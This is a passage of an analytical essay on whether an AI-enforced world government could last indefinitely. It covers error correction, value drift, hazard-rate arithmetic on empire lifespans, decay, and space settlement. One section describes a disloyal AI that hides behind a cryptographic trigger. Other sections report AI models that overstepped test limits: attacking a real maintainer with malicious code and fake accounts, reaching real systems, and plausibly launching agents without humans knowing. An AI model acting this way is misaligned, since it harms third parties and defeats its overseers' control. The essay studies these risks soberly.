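| 7 | 0.00003% |

Longer calculations need more protection against errors, because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. A computer can repeat each step on several pieces of hardware and pass on the most common result. To keep the overall error rate constant, duplication needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A calculation with a trillion steps would need about twice as much duplication as one with a million.

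These figures depend on the errors being independent. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that a flaw in the original design makes every copy give the same wrong answer. The majority will then be wrong at least 0.5% of the time, even with a million copies. Storing the copies on different continents makes it less likely that one earthquake will destroy them all, but it doesn't correct a flaw they all inherited.

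#### Learning without drifting

Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly. It does not prevent value drift, which is unintended change over time in an agent's or institution's aims. An AI system could run perfectly and still change its aims because of something it learned.

If engineers could keep an AI's aims separate from the rest of its thinking, the institution could prevent this just by protecting one file. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and an AI's might be too. Aims also depend on concepts whose meaning can shift. An AI ordered to protect all people might have to decide whether an emulation is a person, and its founders might have disagreed about that.

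Finnveden and colleagues suggest several ways to limit drift even if individual AI systems sometimes change:

- For important or unfamiliar decisions, the institution could start up the original version of the AI, which has had no time to drift.
- It could reset systems that do routine work to a well-tested state as often as necessary.
- Systems that need long experience could work under supervisors that have less experience and are therefore closer to the original.
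- Many systems with slightly different backgrounds could vote, which would remove drift that was effectively random.

An AI reset to a state from the distant past would have to learn about the present before it could judge anything, and whoever briefed it could influence its decision. The institution could present the arguments to several copies in different orders and see whether they agreed. If they disagreed only because of the order, that would be a sign that something had gone wrong. But if an argument misled every copy in the same way, they would all vote for the wrong decision.

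A very cautious institution could refuse to consider any argument that repeatedly caused trouble. It could ban some kinds of philosophy, or stop technological progress to prevent unfamiliar situations from arising. Finnveden and colleagues point out that even incoherent values might survive if nobody were allowed to examine them. Such a society could be stable, but if it stopped inventing things too early, it might be unable to leave Earth before the Sun made the planet uninhabitable.

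Some of these methods would be seriously unethical to use on human minds, and perhaps on AI systems that can suffer, but an unscrupulous institution might still use them.

#### Testing for loyalty

To trust its AI systems, the institution would have to know how they would behave in a crisis. It could test copies of them in thousands of simulated crises. If the testers were at least as capable as the system being tested, they should notice any clue it could use to recognise a simulation.

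However, testers cannot produce every possible input. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but finding the primes from their product can be practically impossible. A disloyal AI could behave well until it saw the factors of a particular large number. It could check them immediately by multiplying them, but no tester could find them to use in a test. The institution could closely supervise the AI whenever it met an input of this kind, and could also examine the AI's internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

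### What would a dominant institution have to control?

A dominant institution could assign one loyal AGI to watch each person. In 2022, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. Watching eight billion people all day would therefore have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. But Finnveden and colleagues cite estimates that the price of computing has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Another decade of such declines would reduce the annual cost to between $2 trillion and $117 trillion. AGI could also make the world much richer, so they think even this much surveillance would eventually take up only a small part of the economy.

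They doubt that an institution would need to go so far. It would mainly have to control weapons and stop people from leaving its territory without permission. Otherwise, someone might build enough military power to resist or destroy it, or those who left could eventually build an independent power.

Most dictatorships also suppress ideas, but an institution that relied on loyal machines for its essential work might have less reason to. People could call it illegitimate without gaining any means of removing it. Finnveden and colleagues mention two possible exceptions. The institution might try to stop people from discovering or spreading arguments that could make its own AI systems disloyal. It might also rely on an older kind of AI for its more stable aims, and would then have to prevent anyone from building a better kind.

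Controlling only weapons and escape might still require very intrusive surveillance, as it would for the night-watchman AI. But any civilisation that wanted to survive weapons of mass destruction would have to do some of this anyway.

Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty here is cybersecurity. The centralisation that protects an institution from rebels could also make it more vulnerable to hackers. If the same software ran every police robot in the world, one successful attack might disable them all. A world with many independent systems would be less exposed.

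### How strong is the argument?

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about preserving information and about defending a dominant institution from other people. They are less confident about aligning AI systems and keeping them aligned. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but they admit that their arguments do not rule out every source of drift.

They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by giving up growth and new technology. Lasting for trillions of years would require travel to other stars and might involve meeting aliens or unknown physical events. Leaving aliens aside, they think a society could probably last that long. They consider their arguments strong enough to support a probability of at least 20% that trillion-year stability is feasible. This estimate covers only whether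 such a society is possible, and people might be unable to agree on one or might not want it.

Finnveden and colleagues expect that if people never learned to align AI, misaligned AI systems would probably end up ruling the world. The result might be a singleton ruled by AI. An AI ruler would have to solve a similar alignment problem itself, because it would need copies and successors that kept its aims.

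#### What AI systems were like in 2026

The evidence from 2026 is discouraging for hopes of building reliably aligned AI soon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on the risk that its models might have harmful aims in high-stakes settings. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also lists limitations, including that its models may be better at acting unnoticed, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

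Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had access only to the report, so this was not a full investigation. Still, a permanent singleton of the kind in *AGI and Lock-in* would need AI as capable as people, so their main reason for thinking the risk was low could not apply to it.

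Some models had already acted against their testers' intentions. The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

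*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the institute's later replays of the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, though when asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. An institution that stored a mind to interpret its aims could have the same problem, because an AI may correctly say what the institution's founders wanted and then do something else. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes their better behaviour harder to interpret.

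Finding such failures can take a long time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, seven months after the incident, in transcripts that the search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

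Other companies' models raised similar concerns. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small group of agents running without humans knowing (*Progress Report*, 2026).

#### What might be possible later

This is consistent with *AGI and Lock-in*, which describes alignment as an unsolved problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask what a wealthy institution could achieve if it had plenty of time and put reliability first. It could choose less capable AI designs if they were easier to inspect, and spend far more on testing than a company trying to release its next model. It could also use AGI to help inspect them.

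The failures of 2026 are therefore good evidence that nobody can yet build a permanent singleton by this method, but weak evidence about what will be possible after another fifty years of research. The argument that it will be possible is also untested, because although researchers have corrected errors in stored data for decades, nobody has kept the aims of a human-level AI fixed while it learned about a changing world.

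A group might become dominant before it had AI that it could trust for long. Finnveden and colleagues note that it would not have to be perfectly stable from the start, because it could first aim to survive for a few decades and use that time to improve its methods. During those decades, however, it would depend on AI systems that it could not fully verify, and an early mistake might remove it from power before it could make itself permanent.

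### A checklist for permanence

The table separates what an institution needs to be dominant now from what it would need to stay in power indefinitely.

| | Enough for dominance | Needed for permanence |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | It can defeat every existing rival | No new rival can form within reach |
| Weapons | It has the strongest ones | It can stop anyone from building weapons that could destroy or displace it |
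| Enforcers | Its soldiers, officials or machines obey it now | It can verify the loyalty of all their replacements |
| Succession | Its current leaders are secure | Every successor keeps the same aims, or the same rules for changing them |
| Aims | It can apply them to familiar problems | It can apply them to new problems without drifting |
| Technology | It is ahead of everyone else | No invention could let a weaker group overtake it or turn its own systems against it |
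| Shared flaws | It can recover from local failures | No single flaw, attack or disaster can disable every copy |
| Escape | People who have left are too weak to threaten it | Nobody can leave and build an independent power |

An institution could meet every condition in the middle column for centuries without being permanent. For example, if all its police robots ran on copies of one AI, they might obey perfectly for 300 years until they met a situation that exposed a flaw they all shared.

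## How small must the risk of failure be?

An institution that lasts for 300 years may still be far from permanent. An institution with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year has a 74% chance of lasting 300 years but almost no chance of lasting a million.

The hazard rate is the chance that something still standing fails in the next year. If an institution's hazard rate *h* never changes, it survives one year with probability 1 − *h*, two years with probability (1 − *h*)², and *T* years with probability

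(1 − *h*)ᵀ ≈ exp(−*hT*)

The approximation is very close when *h* is small. For an even chance of survival, *hT* must equal the natural logarithm of 2, which is about 0.69. An even chance of lasting a million years therefore requires an annual risk of about 7 in 10 million.

| Target | Annual risk for a 50% chance of lasting that long | Annual risk for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 140 | 1 in 950 |
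| 1,000 years | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 9.5 million |
| 1 trillion years | 1 in 1.4 trillion | 1 in 9.5 trillion |

Experience alone could hardly confirm such a low risk. Even a thousand years without failure would be weak evidence, because an institution with a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of failing would have a 37% chance of lasting that long.

### How long did past states last?

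In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Samuel Arbesman examined the lifetimes of 41 empires between 3000 BC and AD 600, using data that Taagepera had compiled. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years, the pattern that a constant hazard rate produces. A constant rate with this mean implies that about 15 of the 41 empires would last less than a century and about 7 would last four centuries or more. The actual numbers are 14 and 6, according to the data reprinted in Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*.

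A mean lifespan of 220 years corresponds to an annual risk of about 0.45%. An empire with that risk has about a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years, and only one on the list did (Elam, in what is now Iran). At the same risk, an empire's chance of lasting a million years would have nearly 2,000 zeros after the decimal point. For an even chance of lasting that long, its annual risk would have to be about 6,500 times smaller.

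A constant hazard rate is "memoryless", so an empire's age doesn't help predict how much longer it will last. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) found the same pattern in a larger set of 168 empires, with a mean lifespan of 298 years. At a constant hazard rate with that mean, an empire has a 3.5% chance of lasting 1,000 years.

Other evidence suggests that age does matter. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that the risk of a premodern state ending rose steeply over its first two centuries and then levelled off. Luke Kemp, one of the researchers, writes in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that this pattern appeared in both of their databases, of 324 and 291 states, and remained when they excluded dynasties, which often end in succession disputes. A person's risk of dying,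 by contrast, doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). Hardly anyone therefore lives much past 100, while a few states have lasted far longer than average.

Suppose a state's annual risk of failure climbs steadily from zero to 0.5% over 200 years and then stays there. The state has a 61% chance of reaching its 200th year, compared with 37% if the risk had been 0.5% from the start. But its chance of lasting 1,000 years is still only 1.1%, compared with 0.7%. The lower early risk gives the state about one extra century in this example, and over a million years only the later level of risk matters. That level might also keep rising. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner, 2026) attributes the decline of 14 empires to an administrative burden that grew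 exponentially.

Researchers may disagree about ageing partly because they count endings differently. Ciliberti treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire but every Chinese dynasty as a separate one. In Kemp's *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024), an "end" may be a complete collapse or just a change of ruling family. Elam lasts 1,000 years in Arbesman's data and about 2,000 in Ciliberti's, while Kemp left it out as too uncertain. Such discrepancies are a problem because the longest-lived states are the most informative about very low risks.

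A singleton might survive a change of ruling family if the same office remained the highest authority. The historical rates may therefore overstate the risk to a singleton, but correcting for this would be very unlikely to make them thousands of times lower.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A singleton's risk of failure would not have to be this small from the start. In the Forethought essay that discusses AGI-enforced treaties, MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably keep power for 10 years. They use that time to secure their position for another 20 years, then those 20 years to secure another 40, and so on. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology to hold power indefinitely.

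After *n* periods, the government has lasted 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years. It passes a million years in its 17th period and a trillion in its 37th. Because there are so few periods, the government can last this long even with a fairly high risk of failure in each one. If that risk is 5%, its chance of surviving the first 17 periods is 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%.

A 5% risk in the first decade is close to the roughly 4.4% per decade that Arbesman's empires faced. But the 17th period lasts about 655,000 years, so a 5% risk over that period means an annual risk of about 1 in 13 million. The government would have to halve its annual risk 16 times in a row to keep the risk per period the same.

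Even this would not be permanent. Its chance of lasting a trillion years would be about 15%, and over longer times the chance would approach zero. A falling annual risk is therefore not enough to make an institution permanent. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* discusses a harsher case, Gott's rule, in which the annual risk is one divided by the institution's age in years. An institution of any age then has an even chance of doubling its age, and one that is 100 years old has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a million.

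To have any chance of lasting forever, a government needs its failure chances to shrink quickly enough. Let *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on be its chances of failing in each period if it has survived the earlier ones. Its chance of surviving every period is

(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

If failure is not certain in any single period, this product is above zero exactly when the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … is finite. Each factor 1 − *p* is at most exp(−*p*), so an infinite sum makes the product zero. If the sum is finite, the chances of failure after some period add up to less than a half, so a government that survives through that period has a better than even chance of never failing.

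| Chance of failing in each period | Survival to a million years | Survival to a trillion years | Survival forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5% | 42% | 15% | 0% |
| 5%, then 5% divided by 2, 3, 4 and so on | 84% | 81% | 0% |
| 5%, then half the previous chance each time | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the last row, the failure chances add up to 10%. In the middle row, each chance is smaller than the one before, but the sum still grows without limit. It grows so slowly that the government would have about a 49% chance of surviving a million periods, which would take vastly longer than a trillion years. The difference between these two rows matters very little over any period that people are likely to care about, though it matters a great deal to whether the government could last forever.

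The arithmetic does not show that the chance of failure would shrink. Past rulers also wanted to entrench themselves, and many had decades of security in which to do it. Yet Scheffer and colleagues found that states became more likely to fail over their first two centuries, whereas escape velocity requires the chance of failure to fall. MacAskill's argument therefore depends on future rulers having much better tools, such as AI systems that stay loyal.

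Whether early success leads to permanent control also depends on rulers continuing to want power. A reader makes this point in a comment on *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, a later post in which MacAskill suggests that a one-month pause in AI development could lead to longer pauses in a similar way. Rulers who felt secure might decide to hold elections or retire.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

#### Common causes

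Estimates of the annual risk can be too low if they treat safeguards as independent. Suppose a singleton falls only if three safeguards fail in the same year, and each has a 1% chance of failing each year. If the failures are independent, the annual risk is one in a million, and the singleton has a 37% chance of lasting a million years. If there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a cyberattack that disables all three, the total risk is about 100 times higher, and the singleton has practically no chance of lasting that long.

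Some dangers might also arrive only after a very long time. Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias) that a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would still have to compete with expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. That would be the 27th period in MacAskill's series, so a government could have made itself safer in each of the first 26 and still face a serious threat.

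#### Unknown hazard rates

Nobody would know a new singleton's annual risk of failure, and using an average of the possible risks can be badly misleading. Suppose a singleton is equally likely to be sturdy, with an annual risk of 1 in 10 million, or fragile, with an annual risk of 1 in 1,000. It has about a 45% chance of lasting a million years, nearly all of it from the possibility that it is sturdy. If we instead used the average risk, about 1 in 2,000, we would conclude that it had almost no chance of lasting that long.

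If the singleton still existed after 5,000 years, the chance that it was sturdy would be over 99%. Its survival would then be a good reason to expect it to last a long time, even though its hazard rate had never changed. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) shows that this can happen even when hazard rates are rising, provided that people are uncertain how high they are.

In a mixture of sturdy and fragile states, the fragile ones tend to fail first, so the average risk among the survivors should fall over time. Scheffer and colleagues found that the risk rose as states aged, so such a mixture cannot explain their result. It might help explain why the risk later levelled off.

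#### Mistakes in the argument

A calculated probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) warn in *Probing the Improbable* that an estimate is suspect if it is much smaller than the chance that the argument is flawed. Suppose engineers calculate that a singleton has a 99.9% chance of lasting a million years, but there is a 10% chance that they have made a mistake so serious that the singleton will almost certainly fail. Its overall chance of lasting that long is then about 90%. This doubt lowers the chance only once, whereas a 10% risk of failure in every period would leave a 17% chance of surviving 17 periods.

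Pessimistic calculations can be wrong too. The figure with nearly 2,000 zeros assumes that a future state would fail at the same rate as ancient empires for a million years. The chance that this assumption is wrong is enormously larger than the figure, so the figure is almost worthless as an estimate of a singleton's chance of lasting that long.

### Are past empires a fair comparison?

Past empires are a weak guide to how long a singleton would last because they all had rivals and mortal rulers. Ciliberti links their constant risk of collapse to competition, since an empire must keep adapting to neighbours that are also adapting. MacAskill argues that past upheaval need not continue, and compares history to roulette, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot.

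But removing rivals would probably not be enough. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* describes a computer model of farming societies in the Old World, in which about 30% of states collapsed from within and growing neighbours annexed the rest. The largest empires had few rivals that could invade them, yet they all eventually collapsed from within. If conquest had also accounted for 70% of the risk to Arbesman's empires, removing it would have raised their mean lifetime from 220 years to about 730. The remaining risk would still be about 2,000 times too high for an even chance of lasting a million years.

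This is a rough calculation from a simulation, but real empires do not seem to have gained much security from their size either. In *Cliopatria*, a database of political entities since 3400 BC, most of the nearly 700 large, long-lasting ones survived for only a few centuries, and so did the very largest.

The historical record is most relevant to a singleton's early decades, when it might still depend on human officials and soldiers. At the rate Arbesman found, a singleton would have about a 20% chance of failing in its first 50 years.

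## Could decay, secession or distance end a singleton?

Having no rivals could make a singleton more likely to fail, because nobody could replace it if it got worse at governing. Robin Hanson raises this possibility in *Will World Government Rot?*, where a system "rots" if it becomes less able to adapt and improve as it ages.

### Decay without competition

Large computer programs are one of Hanson's examples. Programmers keep changing them to add features or to suit new hardware. Many of these changes are haphazard, so parts that used to work separately come to depend on one another. Each new change is then more likely to break something else, so changes take more work and programmers make fewer of them. Tidying up the structure helps only for a while, and programmers almost always end up replacing the program with one written from scratch.

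Laws can become tangled in a similar way. Suppose a world government used its tax records to run elections, pay pensions and track the sale of dangerous chemicals. It could not reform its tax system without also changing how it did those things. But governments sometimes simplify their laws, as the Roman emperor Justinian did in the sixth century.

If one firm in an industry becomes rigid, its competitors take its customers, and the industry as a whole tends to keep improving. A world government would have no competitors to replace it if it became rigid. Hanson asks whether global governance is more like a competitive industry or a single firm. He doesn't claim to know, but suggests that a very simple government made of separate parts might avoid the problem.

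The evidence Hanson cites supports a loss of growth better than collapse. Older firms tend to grow more slowly, but their chance of dying does not seem to depend on age. Industries with very few firms innovate much less than those with many. Hanson later added the finding by Scheffer and colleagues that premodern states became more likely to fail as they aged, but those states, unlike a singleton, had rivals.

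Decay often ends a program or a firm only because people can replace it with something better. A singleton without competitors might therefore decay faster and still last longer. Decay would end it only if the singleton lost an ability it needed to survive. For example, if its inspectors took ten years to add a chemical to the list of banned weapons, rebels could use that chemical in the meantime.

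A singleton could avoid decay through the stagnation that *AGI and Lock-in* describes. Computer programs decay as people adapt them to new conditions, so a government that never had to adapt should decay much less. But a new disease or a change in the climate might still force it to adapt.

Storing exact copies of the government's AI systems would not prevent decay. In his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson points out that software is immortal yet consistently rots. Firms, clubs and nations can also outlive their members, but their values often change greatly. Error correction could preserve a program perfectly for a million years, but it would still be designed for the world in which it was written.

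### Could a singleton compete with itself?

Bostrom argues that a good singleton could make up for the lack of outside competition by keeping different societies within it. If 200 provinces ran their health services differently, for example, the worst could copy the best. He adds that a superintelligent singleton might increase its internal diversity with evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variations and keep the most successful.

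Hanson agrees that governments often use competition in this way, but he notes in *Dangers of Competent Governance* that they have usually also faced competitors at larger scales. Provinces could replace a bad health service but not a bad central government. The centre would also decide which experiments to allow and which results counted as success.

The hardest part to renew this way would be the security system, which is what makes the order a singleton. A world government could hardly let two independent armies compete, because the winner might overthrow it. It could instead design a new security system, test it against the old one in simulations, and switch if the new one did better. AI could make this much easier, but the officials or machines running the old system would have to judge the test fairly and then give up their power.

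Bostrom's reply is therefore fairly convincing for schools, industries and local laws, but much weaker for the central authority. A central authority with only a few duties would have less to renew, so it might decay more slowly than a government that ran everything.

Hanson thinks some world governments might avoid rapid decay. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he writes that a world government of any existing kind probably would not last long. He is more worried about futarchy, a system he proposed in which people choose measurable goals and betting markets predict which policies will achieve them. A world futarchy given the goal of lasting as long as possible while pleasing its residents might be very good at preventing rivals from forming, and it might also let the population shrink comfortably towards extinction.

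### Karnofsky's weak point

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, and he considers lock-in one of the two weakest points in that argument. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he calls his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident in his thinking.

Karnofsky expects technology to weaken most of the forces, such as ageing, that have changed past societies. But it seems less likely to end competition between societies, since even a government with total control at home could be attacked from abroad.

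He gives several reasons why competition might end anyway. A country that developed advanced AI a few months before its rivals might gain the equivalent of several centuries of progress and take control of the Earth. The major powers might also agree to divide the galaxy, though this would create several independent authorities unless something bound them together.

He also thinks that societies may eventually settle into a stable form even if most do not want to. An open society can choose to lock itself in at any time but cannot easily undo that choice. This is a reason to expect locked-in societies to become common, though each might still fail. Suppose an open society has a 1 in 1,000 chance of locking itself in each year, and a locked-in one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking open. Over the long run, the world would be locked in about 91% of the time, but each locked-in period would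 last only 10,000 years on average.

Karnofsky thinks most of his wider argument would hold without lock-in, because this century might still be the last chance to shape the change from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. His doubt about competition is a bigger problem for the case for a permanent singleton, because a singleton that settled other planets might create its own competitors.

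### Settlements that break away

In *Dark Skies* (2020), Daniel Deudney argues that humanity's spread to many worlds would probably produce rival states highly prone to total war. Colonists would need to move asteroids, and could use the same technique to turn them into "planetoid bombs" millions of times more destructive than all nuclear weapons. A single rebellious settlement with this technology could threaten a singleton's existence.

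Deudney's argument relies mostly on settlements within the solar system, according to *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*. A message takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a government on Earth could send orders there much faster than Rome could send them to Britain. Distance would matter less than who controlled a Martian settlement's essential systems.

Bleddyn Bowen explains in a review of the book that a small number of people would control the air, water and light in a space habitat. Deudney thinks this would increase the risk of dictatorship, and Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* lists "hierarchy enablement" among his six threats. The same control could help a governor secede, because residents who depended on the governor for air could hardly take the centre's side. But if machines controlled by the centre ran the air supply, the governor would depend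 on the centre.

### When help is decades away

Settlements around other stars would be much harder to supervise. The table shows how long a singleton on Earth would need to hear of a revolt and get a fleet there at a quarter of the speed of light.

| Location of the revolt | Time for the news to reach Earth | Time until the fleet arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun | 4.2 years | 21 years |
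| Gliese 581, another nearby star | 20 years | 102 years |
| The far side of the Milky Way | About 75,000 years | About 375,000 years |
| The Andromeda Galaxy | 2.5 million years | 12.5 million years |

Torres argues in a 2018 Nautilus article that no government could keep order over such distances. Settlers would adapt to different worlds and alter their bodies and minds, until they became separate species with different cultures and beliefs. They would find it hard to trust one another and would arm themselves in case of attack. Deterrence might also fail, because a settlement with billions of potential enemies might not know which of them had attacked it.

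In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher argues that isolated settlements would have less reason to fight, since they would not compete for the same resources and would rarely communicate. This is a good objection to Torres's prediction of war, but independent settlements within reach of one another would end a singleton even if they lived in peace.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He compares delays of years or decades with those in ancient empires, especially if people live much longer in future, and thinks that only delays of millennia or more would have some of the effects Torres describes. This comparison understates the risk to a singleton, because the Mongol Empire broke up even though news could cross it in far less than a decade. Distance would also give rebels time to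 prepare, since a governor at Gliese 581 would have a century before a fleet arrived.

### Could shared aims replace supervision?

A singleton might not need to supervise settlements that shared its goals. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution could send out expeditions whose aims would never change. If two settlements developed different methods and later met, they could resolve their differences using a procedure both had carried from the start.

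#### Selection at the frontier

The model of space colonisation in Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) suggests a danger in this plan. Hanson assumes that colonists have varied or changeable values, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that whoever reaches an unclaimed star first can keep it. He then asks which colonists will end up at the leading edge of the expansion.

Suppose a colony has resources *R* to spend on ships that each use up *C*, and *A* ships must set out for one to survive the journey. If unclaimed stars are plentiful, the colony will found on average

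*R* / (*C* × *A*)

new colonies. If this number is above one, some colonists can leave a little earlier or fly a little further and still maintain their numbers. Their descendants will pull ahead of everyone else. This continues until the number at the leading edge falls to one, so a colony that launches 1,000 ships can expect to lose 999 of them. Colonists who stop to do anything else fall behind.

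The model assumes that no authority can coordinate the colonists, so it does not show that a singleton would lose control. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) writes that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period. But if a few frontier ships lost their original aims and pursued only speed, competition might favour them.

Shulman argued in 2012 that colonists who aimed only to spread quickly would have a tiny advantage. Colonists with other aims could travel just as fast as possible and wait to pursue those aims until they had reached the last stars they could. They would just need to carry a little more data. If this slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling ten billion light-years. They could not race much farther than that because the universe is expanding.

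The number of generations also matters. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short journeys, which allow many generations of colonists and therefore a lot of selection, with long-range colonisation that needs only a few generations. Suppose each new generation has a one in a billion chance of changing its aims. A line of colonists crossing ten billion light-years in steps of ten light-years would go through a billion generations and have a 37% chance of keeping its aims throughout. With only ten generations, it would almost certainly keep them.

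#### What the settlements would lose

These replies answer Hanson's point about speed much better than they answer the worry that something will go wrong somewhere. If a singleton founded a billion settlements directly from Earth, each with the same one in a billion risk of having the wrong aims, it should expect one of them to have the wrong aims. Loyal neighbours might defeat that settlement, but they would have to notice the change first.

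Distance would also remove one of the safeguards in *AGI and Lock-in*. For complicated aims, Finnveden and colleagues tend to favour a central interpreter that other AI systems can consult about unclear cases. If systems in different places interpret the aims for themselves, they may develop slightly different values and come into conflict. A settlement 20 light-years from the interpreter would wait 40 years for an answer, so it would have to decide urgent questions itself.

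A singleton that only wanted to outlast the Earth could avoid much of this risk by settling only a few neighbouring systems. It would have fewer settlements to check and shorter delays, but it would have to stop its people from leaving for more distant stars.

### When would distant settlements still be one singleton?

Under Bostrom's definition, shared values can be enough to form a single agency, so a singleton does not need a capital that sends out orders. But the definition rules out independent colonies within reach, so whether distant settlements can belong to a singleton depends on what makes a settlement independent.

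It seems reasonable to treat settlements as parts of one singleton if:

- they have the same aims for the whole domain, and not just similar aims for themselves;
- they accept the same procedure for settling disputes and changing the rules;
- they would act together against a settlement that abandoned those aims;
- they can stop such a settlement, or any other new rival, before it becomes a serious threat.

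Two settlements could meet the first condition if both wanted to prevent torture everywhere, but they would fail it if each wanted to control the galaxy, even with identical instructions from their founders.

The last condition is the hardest to meet over long distances. Settlements could respond on their own to dangers they had planned for. But if one of them invented a new weapon, the others might not hear of it until it arrived. Shared aims can therefore replace orders from a centre, though nearby settlements must still respond in time.

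If settlements moved permanently out of one another's reach, each could become a separate singleton. *AGI and Lock-in* cites a prediction that in about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have put all but the nearest few dozen galaxies out of reach. A singleton that had spread further would then split into many, even without a rebellion.

### Why alien civilisations are an exception

Finnveden and colleagues accept that their case for stability does not cover alien civilisations. A dominant institution could stop rivals on Earth from growing strong, but aliens could already be at least as strong as it when the two first met. The outcome might then depend on whether settled territory was easier to defend than to attack.

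They think first contact is probably billions of years away, even assuming aliens are fairly common. Hanson estimates roughly one billion years. Contact that late wouldn't threaten a singleton that lasts a few million years, but it would matter to one trying to last a trillion.

The lack of visible aliens is only weak evidence that none will come. In Hanson's 1998 model, a region that colonists passed through long ago could look almost empty, with large amounts of unused resources, because nearly all the colonists had moved on with the frontier.

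Staying out of space would not keep a singleton safe. Ćirković points out that a humanity that gave up space would leave its resources to any other species that wanted them, and would be an easy target if that species were hostile. The Sun is also likely to kill all complex life on Earth within one to two billion years. Expanding would make the singleton stronger and help it survive the loss of Earth, but it would create distant settlements that might become rivals.

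If a singleton controlled its whole group of galaxies when the others moved out of reach, it would never have to face outsiders again.

### Which objections are hardest to overcome?

The table ranks the objections from hardest to easiest to overcome with better technology.

| Objection | What it depends on most | What might overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Aliens might be stronger | Physics, and who else exists | Strong defences or early expansion, though neither would guarantee safety |
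| Distant settlements might become rivals | Physics and imperfect AI | Settlers whose aims never change, or staying close together |
| The central authority might decay | Imperfect AI and human staff | Machines that can redesign their own institutions without changing their aims |
| Nearby settlements might secede | Human staff | Loyal machines in control of weapons and life support |

Distance is a smaller threat to a singleton than aliens are. The speed of light limits how well a singleton can supervise distant settlements, but this matters only if the settlements might change their aims. A singleton can also choose how far to expand, but it can't control whether aliens exist.

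Decay is harder to assess. Loyal machines would prevent the decay caused by officials protecting their jobs or departments, but not the decay caused by repeatedly adapting a complicated system. Nobody yet knows how to prevent this in large programs.

The easiest problems to overcome would probably come first. A singleton might face a rebellion on Mars within decades, when it still relied on human governors, and signs of decay within a few centuries. It might not meet an alien civilisation for a billion years.

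## How are singletons and lock-in related?

A singleton could last for a million years without settling much else about the future. For example, a world republic might change its economic system every century and its constitution every few centuries. If a singleton's laws and aims also stayed the same, most writers would call the result lock-in, though they define the term differently.

### Rival definitions

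- Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, classifies existential catastrophes by which aspects of the future get locked in. He uses the term for key aspects that have become "almost impossible to change".
- *AGI and Lock-in* defines it by a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run.
- Riedel (2021), in *Value lock-in notes*, starts from a singleton. If an AGI is a singleton and its values do not change over time, those values are locked in.
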